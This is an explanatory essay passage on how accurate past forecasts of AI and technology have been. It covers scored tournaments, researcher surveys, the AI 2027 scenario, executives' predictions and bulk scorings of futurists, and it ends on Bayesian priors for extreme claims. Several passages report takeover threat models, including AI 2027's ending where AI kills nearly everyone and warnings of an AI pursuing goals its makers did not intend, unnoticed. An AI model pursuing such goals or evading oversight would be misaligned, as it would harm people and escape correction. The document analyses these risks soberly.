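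Other readers raised more fundamental objections. Cotra had compared human engineering with nature using examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* observes that most of these examples would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms of 2020. Another commenter, on the Astral Codex Ten review, suspects that social pressure shaped the result, though outsiders cannot settle whether it did. This commenter thinks that with a better figure for algorithms, Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The reply was that she had little freedom to adjust that figure, because only one suitable study existed. The critic answered that her later update shortened the timeline in about five other ways, so she could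 have adjusted other parts of the forecast.

Nobody has built AGI yet, so Alexander was comparing an old forecast with newer ones. He reports that the corrected numbers give 2030, which matches what people now expect. This shows that the model is consistent with current opinion, but not that current opinion is right. The errors in the growth rates, however, have been measured.

### The 2022 tournament

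Early in the decade, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged a contest to forecast benchmark scores. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, professional forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts also underestimated progress, but superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events, mainly in politics and economics) underestimated it the most.

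The largest test of this kind began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI's results on tests.

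| Test | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual result | Probability specialists gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters much more so. As a rough measure of the difference, the specialists gave the Olympiad result a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did (8.6% against 2.3%). If the four tests were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65, which by Bayes' rule would be strong evidence for the specialists' picture of AI. The real figure is much lower because one surge in language models raised all four scores.

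The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when specialists had predicted $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while specialists had predicted 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical member of either group did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute points out that these two methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. But extending the trend was also more accurate than the experts on the cost of solar power, which was changing fast.

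### Researchers and the date for mathematics

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (December 2024), the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054, about thirty years away. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

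Other well-informed people did little better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and expected rapid progress, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He later explained that he had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

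A median doesn't show how confident the researchers were. Someone who answered 2054 might still have given 2026 a chance of several per cent. But their answers to other questions give reasons to distrust the dates. They were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when every occupation would become fully automatable. These are nearly the same event, but the median dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so at least one must be badly wrong. The people who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap.

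The researchers' first date has also moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A forecaster who uses evidence well should revise about equally often in each direction, because anyone who expects to lower an estimate next year should lower it now. Four surveys with different respondents are too few to prove a bias, and most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The 2016 survey had also looked accurate for a while. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked its 32 milestones about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

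About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 replied. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds participants, so the people closest to the newest models had less influence on the forecast dates.

### Forecasts one or two years ahead

Forecasts over shorter periods did better. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers what would happen by the end of the year, and 421 answered. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median answers with the results.

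| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: research tasks in machine learning (1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
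| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were mostly close, but OpenAI announced the results of a new model, o3, while forecasters were still answering. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 that people gave before they knew of the result. The accurate median forecast of 40% partly reflects what forecasters learned from the announcement.

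The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Some respondents may have misread the question, and the $4.7 billion starting figure was several months old. Epoch AI's reviewer estimates that even tripling a better starting figure, the fastest growth most people assumed, would have given only about $19 billion. So the respondents, who were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

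In October 2026, Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. In August 2025 he had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of his panel, though AI Digest readers had forecast a score above 32% for the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

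Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a typical benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero can soon climb quickly.

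He graded his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. The forecasts are also correlated, because faster AI progress than expected would make most of them wrong in the same direction. They are better evidence that people underestimated AI progress in this period than that people always underestimate it, and forecasters in the 1960s overestimated it.

### AI 2027

The most detailed of the extreme predictions is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027. This speeds up research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, follows within the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone.

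The AI 2027 team did not think its scenario was the most probable course of events as a whole. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and other team members expected it later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning the team saw roughly a one-in-five chance of something faster.

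*AI 2027* included many numbers so that people could check the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario for each number, with 100% meaning that progress matched the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected rise. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and revised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. Another way of averaging had already given 75% or more in February, but they considered it less reliable.

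The scenario reaches superintelligence about 2.7 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 4.2 years (2.7/0.65), until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 3.6 years, until late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought companies would be unable to keep increasing computing power and staff as quickly.

For such a dramatic scenario, 65 to 75% is a good result, and far better than Simon's or Good's. But only the scenario's ordinary predictions have reached their dates. Revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 show whether AI was improving quickly, and many people who reject the scenario also believed it was. The extreme claim is that automated AI research will keep accelerating itself and produce superintelligence within months. The most relevant measure for that claim is how much AI speeds up AI research, which was behind the scenario's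 pace at the end of 2025.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved back and forth. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In February 2026 his median forecast for it was 2029. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then reported that staff surveys at Anthropic suggested AI's multiplying effect on coding had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but warned that employees probably overestimate the effect. By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought the explosion would probably come in 2027 "after all". It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but changes of several years within a few months show that the range around any one date should be wide.

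### Dates from company leaders

Todd found that AI company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

In the best-known example, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, people were still writing most of the world's new software. That October, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with, but most listeners had understood him to be making a much broader claim.

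Elon Musk's predicted dates were less accurate. In July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would complete the basic functions of a fully self-driving car that year. Five years later, drivers still had to supervise the system Tesla sold them. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. Two years later, AI was ahead of most experts in some subjects, but no system matched the most capable people in every subject. Todd's allowance of a year or so therefore seems reasonable for software from the leading laboratories, but it would have been too short for Musk's forecast about cars.

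Executives have an incentive to promise early results because they are raising money and recruiting staff. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Output and jobs

Forecasts about the economy have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by late 2026, and he reports that none has appeared. The panel's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, about four times the level when they answered, but assisting with an hour's work falls far short of replacing the worker. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in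 the spring of 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect than they had nine months before.

A prediction about jobs can fail even when the technology arrives. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes him explaining why they didn't. AI did make reading a scan faster and cheaper, but hospitals responded by doing more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and only read scans, while most radiologists also do other work. Hinton understood neural networks, but his forecast also depended on what hospitals buy and what radiologists do, just as Strauss's depended on what makes up an electricity bill.

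The cautious forecasters deserve limited credit so far. Predicting no great change in a large economy over two years is nearly always right, just as the no-change rule did well in the tournament. Revenue has grown faster than even optimists expected, and an effect on output could follow later. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

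Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for the difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, but argue that the pace will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on the technology. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended tasks.

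This view fits the record well. Forecasters were most wrong about FrontierMath problems and Lean proofs, both of which a computer can check. But nearly every scored capability forecast concerns tasks like these, because only they can be scored cleanly. The record is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at running a hospital department or choosing a research programme. Someone who expects a rapid takeoff could also accept all of this evidence and argue that slow institutions won't matter once AI can do the research itself. The two views differ mainly in their predictions for the next few years.

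### Extreme predictions still open

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Even most people who worry about AI takeover think the danger is more likely a few years away than a few months.

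Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10%. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, up from 5% the year before. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports much lower estimates from a project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to run, which uses AI systems as forecasters. It puts the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they conflict less than they seem to, but 50% and 5% are still far apart. Some critics argue that no such probability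 has any real basis.

The scored forecasts show that most people in AI have underestimated progress since 2022. This weakens the argument against the warnings that people in AI always expect too much too soon, which was reasonable in 2022. Anyone who still gives short timelines almost no chance needs a better reason.

A takeover, however, would require not only fast progress but also an AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and people who fail to notice or stop it. Nobody has scored forecasts of those last two steps, and accuracy in forecasting benchmarks has so far given no reason to favour either high or low estimates of catastrophic risk. The tournament's organisers found that the correlations between accuracy on questions with known outcomes and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey too, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were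 about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The most useful evidence in the meantime concerns the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. On 5 November 2026 the testing organisation METR reported that AI was improving roughly twice as fast at Anthropic as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, but Anthropic withheld the most important data. Two weeks later OpenAI published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase. Cotra, whose 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s and who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and also called for far more and better evidence.

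If Christiano is wrong, the passing years will provide only weak evidence against his warning. He said "high" without giving a figure, so it is unclear what probability he meant, as with Fermi's "remote possibility". Suppose he meant 40%, and a sceptic says 1%. If three years pass without a takeover, the odds on his view against the sceptic's are multiplied by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.6, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If he is right, people may no longer be able to check the forecast. Tetlock's project tries to address this by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Those would be frequent enough to check, though a good record on them would only partly carry over to a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

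## What happens when old forecasts are scored in bulk

To estimate how often predictions come true in general, a few researchers have scored every technology forecast in a book, or every one that meets some rule. Famous cases like atomic energy and Mars can't show the general rate because they leave out the dull successes and forgotten failures. The hit rates (the share of forecasts that came true) range from under 10% to over 80%. Different people scoring Ray Kurzweil's forecasts have arrived at rates at both ends of that range.

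### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned professional futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and Muehlhauser (2017) reports that about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

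Some fields were much easier to forecast than others. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and that anyone could see this in 1967. Moore had published his forecast for computer chips two years earlier.

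A 45% hit rate is good calibration only for forecasters who were about 45% sure, and Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much surer than that. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. Their wording is looser than that, but he supports his reading well with the book's separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a chance above 83%.

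Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" means 65 to 90%. Even if 90 of the forecasts had only a 65% chance and the other ten had none, nearly 60 should have come true. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading. If they had assigned 90% to every item, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), compared with 0.25 for assigning 50% to each.

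### Forecasts with dates and forecasts of weapons

Fye and colleagues tested dates more strictly in 2013. They gathered forecasts that named a year and counted one as successful only if it was off by no more than 30% of its length, so a forecast made ten years ahead could be up to three years early or late. They excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. Of the forecasts made up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of those made 11 or more years ahead. These figures understate the decline in accuracy, because longer forecasts were allowed larger errors.

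Kott and Perconti, by contrast, found that forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead were 76% accurate on average. They took 81 predictions about warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1990 and 2000, one of them a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

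Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if one developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use by 2020, no matter how early the technology had appeared. They tested feasibility, with a loose deadline, while Fye and colleagues tested dates. This difference fits the cases of spaceflight and early AI, in which the forecasters were better at predicting what people could build than when they would build it. Kott and Perconti chose their rule because whether an army buys a weapon depends on wars and politics, which they thought people should forecast separately.

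Other choices also affected the score. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess. They also removed forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available". This is unfair to careful forecasters and makes it impossible to check anyone's calibration. They got an even higher figure, 89%, by counting a forecast as correct if it pointed to a field that had advanced and was still being researched. That standard would count a prediction of fusion power by 1980 as correct. Kott was the chief scientist and Perconti the director of the Army's research laboratory, which uses long-range forecasts to plan its work, so they had some reason to hope for a good result.

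Their most useful finding is that forecasts about information technology scored 0.87 on average, and forecasts about physical technology 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright had found the same pattern in a list made thirty years earlier, so it is probably real. But both lists cover years when Moore's law held, and a forecaster in a period without such a trend might find computing no easier to predict than anything else.

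### Two verdicts on futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that past thinkers were bad at predicting the future, and that we remember only the lucky ones. To test this, he commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted forecasters who were famous for something other than their predictions, and he picked these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction.

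Arb's researchers searched about a third of that non-fiction and found hundreds of predictions, which contractors helped them score. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Most of these had no date, so Arb usually assumed the writer's average horizon. The hit rates below leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column is the total minus the predictions about technical capabilities.

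| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Technical capabilities only | Economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three writers were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how people would use them. Asimov's 73% is based on only 15 predictions. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and concludes that the three together were mediocre but not hopeless. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly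 sums up Arb's findings as not great but not terrible.

The software engineer Dan Luu came to the opposite conclusion. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged the predictions himself, as literally as he could. Kurzweil got 7% right, the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3% in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Other futurists were too vague to score. Every prediction by O'Neill that Luu could check was wrong, including one that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. Luu blames futurists' habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they hardly understand.

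Luu contrasts them with people who knew their field in detail, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, and Luu admits the bias in choosing someone he remembered as a good forecaster. It is plausible that detailed knowledge made the difference, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

Luu also objects to how the science fiction writers were scored. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as a failure would lower the rates to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu would also exclude some of the successes, such as a statement that computers "may well" foster human creativity, because nothing could have proved it wrong. But he accepts that the three writers would still score higher than his futurists if near misses counted as misses. The two men therefore assessed different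 people as well as using different rules.

Even a short sentence can be hard to score. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this prediction wrong. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that the first satellite flew eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that the passage was about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people. The same commenter persuaded Arb to withdraw the credit it had given Heinlein for predicting that one electronic brain would control all aircraft. The data collector agreed that most of the entries were very far from questions with a clear answer.

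Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's "poor" differ partly because they were answering different questions. Karnofsky distinguishes being overconfident from having nothing useful to say, and thinks past futurists were only overconfident. That distinction is reasonable for someone deciding whether a possibility deserves study, but Luu's stricter count matters more to someone who has to spend money on a prediction as written.

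### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure he still gave when Fortune (2017) interviewed him. The United Nations website AI for Good quotes him as saying that 86% were correct "to the year", but by his own count only the 115 entirely correct predictions, or 78%, were.

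| Judge | Predictions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various dates up to 2019 | 7% |

The earlier count appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring his predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". The volunteers' ratings come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The table counts "weakly true" ratings as right.

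Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% come from different sets of predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list of predictions from several books, because a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited it in support of the 86%. The fair comparison is between Kurzweil and the volunteers, who judged the same book for the same year and gave him half his own score or less.

Most of the remaining difference comes from how generously each judge interpreted the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carry phones and music players in their pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" by counting the printer on the desk and noting that some devices had several processors. Luu, at the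 other extreme, marked as wrong a prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the part about book-sized computers had come true.

Predictions that come true late are also hard to score. Kurzweil argues that his predictions were for decades, not single years, so one that comes true a year or two late is essentially correct. He also points out that his critics usually said he was wrong by many decades. This is a fair defence of his claims about feasibility, but it doesn't excuse the dates, and he regards precise timing as the main strength of his method. He admitted to Fortune that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009.

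The judges disagreed on how many predictions the book contains. Splitting one sentence into two can change the hit rate. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which turned a failed prediction into a 50% success. Counts by language models have varied too. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, asked a model in early 2025 to list the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, and it found from 6 to 17 on different runs. A later model was more consistent, and 7 of the 10 predictions that matched Arb's received the same score.

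The method of combining judges' ratings also matters. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of the individual ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu prefers to average the ratings for each prediction, and by that method only 3 of the 105 (3%) round to "true". But averaging pulls results towards the middle from both ends, so only 32 (30%) round to "false". Either way, Kurzweil did much worse for 2019 than for 2009, as one would expect from Fye's results.

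### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose that a forecaster makes ten predictions that any informed person would consider 95% likely, such as that most local roads will still be ordinary roads, and ten that the same person would consider 5% likely. With no special insight at all, the forecaster should expect

10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 10

successes out of 20, a hit rate of 50%. Another forecaster who makes 20 predictions of the second kind and gets ten right has the same hit rate, but must know something that other people don't. A better measure is therefore

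successes − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

where each q is the probability that informed people at the time would have given to one prediction. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 9.

Hardly anyone recorded how likely these predictions seemed when they were made. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's list, so it is hard to say whether a hit rate of 45% is good. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, but when a reader asked for the chance rate, he had only an impression to offer. The economist Bryan Caplan's record shows that a hit rate can mean little by itself. By 2022 he had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against people with extreme opinions. This shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but the same method would not have led anyone to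 predict the web.

Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, but Asimov and Clarke got 48% and 58% of theirs right, slightly better than they did on the rest. The numbers are small, so Asimov and Clarke's result may be luck. Hindsight may also have affected the difficulty ratings. The scorers lived in a world with smartphones, so a correct prediction of one would look more prescient to them than a wrong prediction of a hovering car.

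A study of mental health care comes closer to having a benchmark. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine others would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right thirty years later. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty. Coin tossing is a weak benchmark, though, and the 2022 tournament used a better one, the simple rule of predicting no change.

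### Tetlock on long horizons

Tetlock's research on political experts avoids many of these problems, because he asks for probabilities on questions with clear answers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that experts' accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, nearing chance at about five years. They saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits.

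In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues reported a partial exception. They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders. The researchers had picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

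So expertise can help with forecasts decades ahead on some questions, though these were easier than forecasting a new technology. By 1988, people had known for over forty years that nuclear weapons were feasible. The experts had to judge which governments would want them and be able to get them, and weapons programmes take years and usually leave some trace.

### How few of the scored forecasts were extreme

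Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because they involve surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and training in calibration. One commenter on his post expected them to be less reliable, arguing that people who write such reports care too much about looking respectable. The commenter has some support from the record since then, because the surveys and Cotra's 2020 estimate, which was one of those reports, predicted slower progress than occurred. Futurists like Kurzweil usually predicted faster progress than occurred, so the extra effort led to errors in the other direction.

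Another commenter objected that AI that does science far faster than people, or human minds copied into computers, would be a much larger change than almost anything Arb scored. The other collections also cover mostly smaller changes, since most of their items are products or weapons. Human hibernation is among the strangest items on Kahn and Wiener's list. So we can't assume that a 45% hit rate for predictions about communication satellites and mining methods also applies to predictions of the end of disease or an intelligence explosion.

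Even a collection with a few extreme predictions would reveal little about how often they come true. If five independent extreme predictions all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate all five would fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty come true, a researcher would need about 59 failures in a row. Extreme predictions are also seldom independent, because many of them rest on the same idea.

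Extreme confidence is almost as poorly tested, because most of these forecasters gave no probabilities and so their calibration can't be scored. The studies also contain very few flat dismissals, and Kott and Perconti point out that theirs did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. If an expert had said in 1967 that none of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would ever work, they would have been wrong about 45 of them, but nobody collected forecasts like that.

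## How improbable an extreme claim is before its arguments are heard

Researchers have scored too few extreme predictions to measure how often they come true, so anyone judging a new one must choose a starting probability some other way. A popular rule, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous around 1980, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule is sound, but it leaves open what makes a claim extraordinary, and reasonable people can choose starting probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands.

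In *Of Miracles*, an essay from 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argued that when someone reports a miracle, we should compare how likely it is that the miracle happened with how likely it is that the witness is lying or mistaken, and reject the less likely explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates this test using Bayes' rule. If the evidence would almost certainly appear were the claim true, the claim ends up more likely than not only if its prior probability is higher than the chance of seeing that evidence were the claim false. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while a claim with a prior of 1 in 10 needs evidence only 9 times as likely.

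Such evidence can build up from ordinary pieces. In 1837 the computing pioneer Charles Babbage pointed out that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability, as long as each tells the truth more often than not. Six independent witnesses who each multiply the odds of a claim by 10 together multiply them by a million. But experts who all learned about a technology from the same book are not independent.

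Hume's test also needs a correction, which Millican (2025) illustrates with lotteries in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a newspaper prints the right winning number 99% of the time. A woman reads that her ticket has won. Her chance of winning was 0.1% and the paper's chance of a mistake was 1%, so by Hume's test it seems she should not believe the report. Yet she should be 99% sure she won, because a misprint could show any of 999 wrong numbers and would hardly ever show hers. She should compare her chance of winning with the chance that the paper would print her number by mistake.

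For predictions about technology, the correction often favours the sceptic, because mistaken predictions cluster around exciting outcomes, whereas misprints are equally likely to produce any number. Hume noticed that people enjoy wonder and like to pass on stories that cause it, so we would expect to hear predictions that a new machine will end disease whether or not it ever does.

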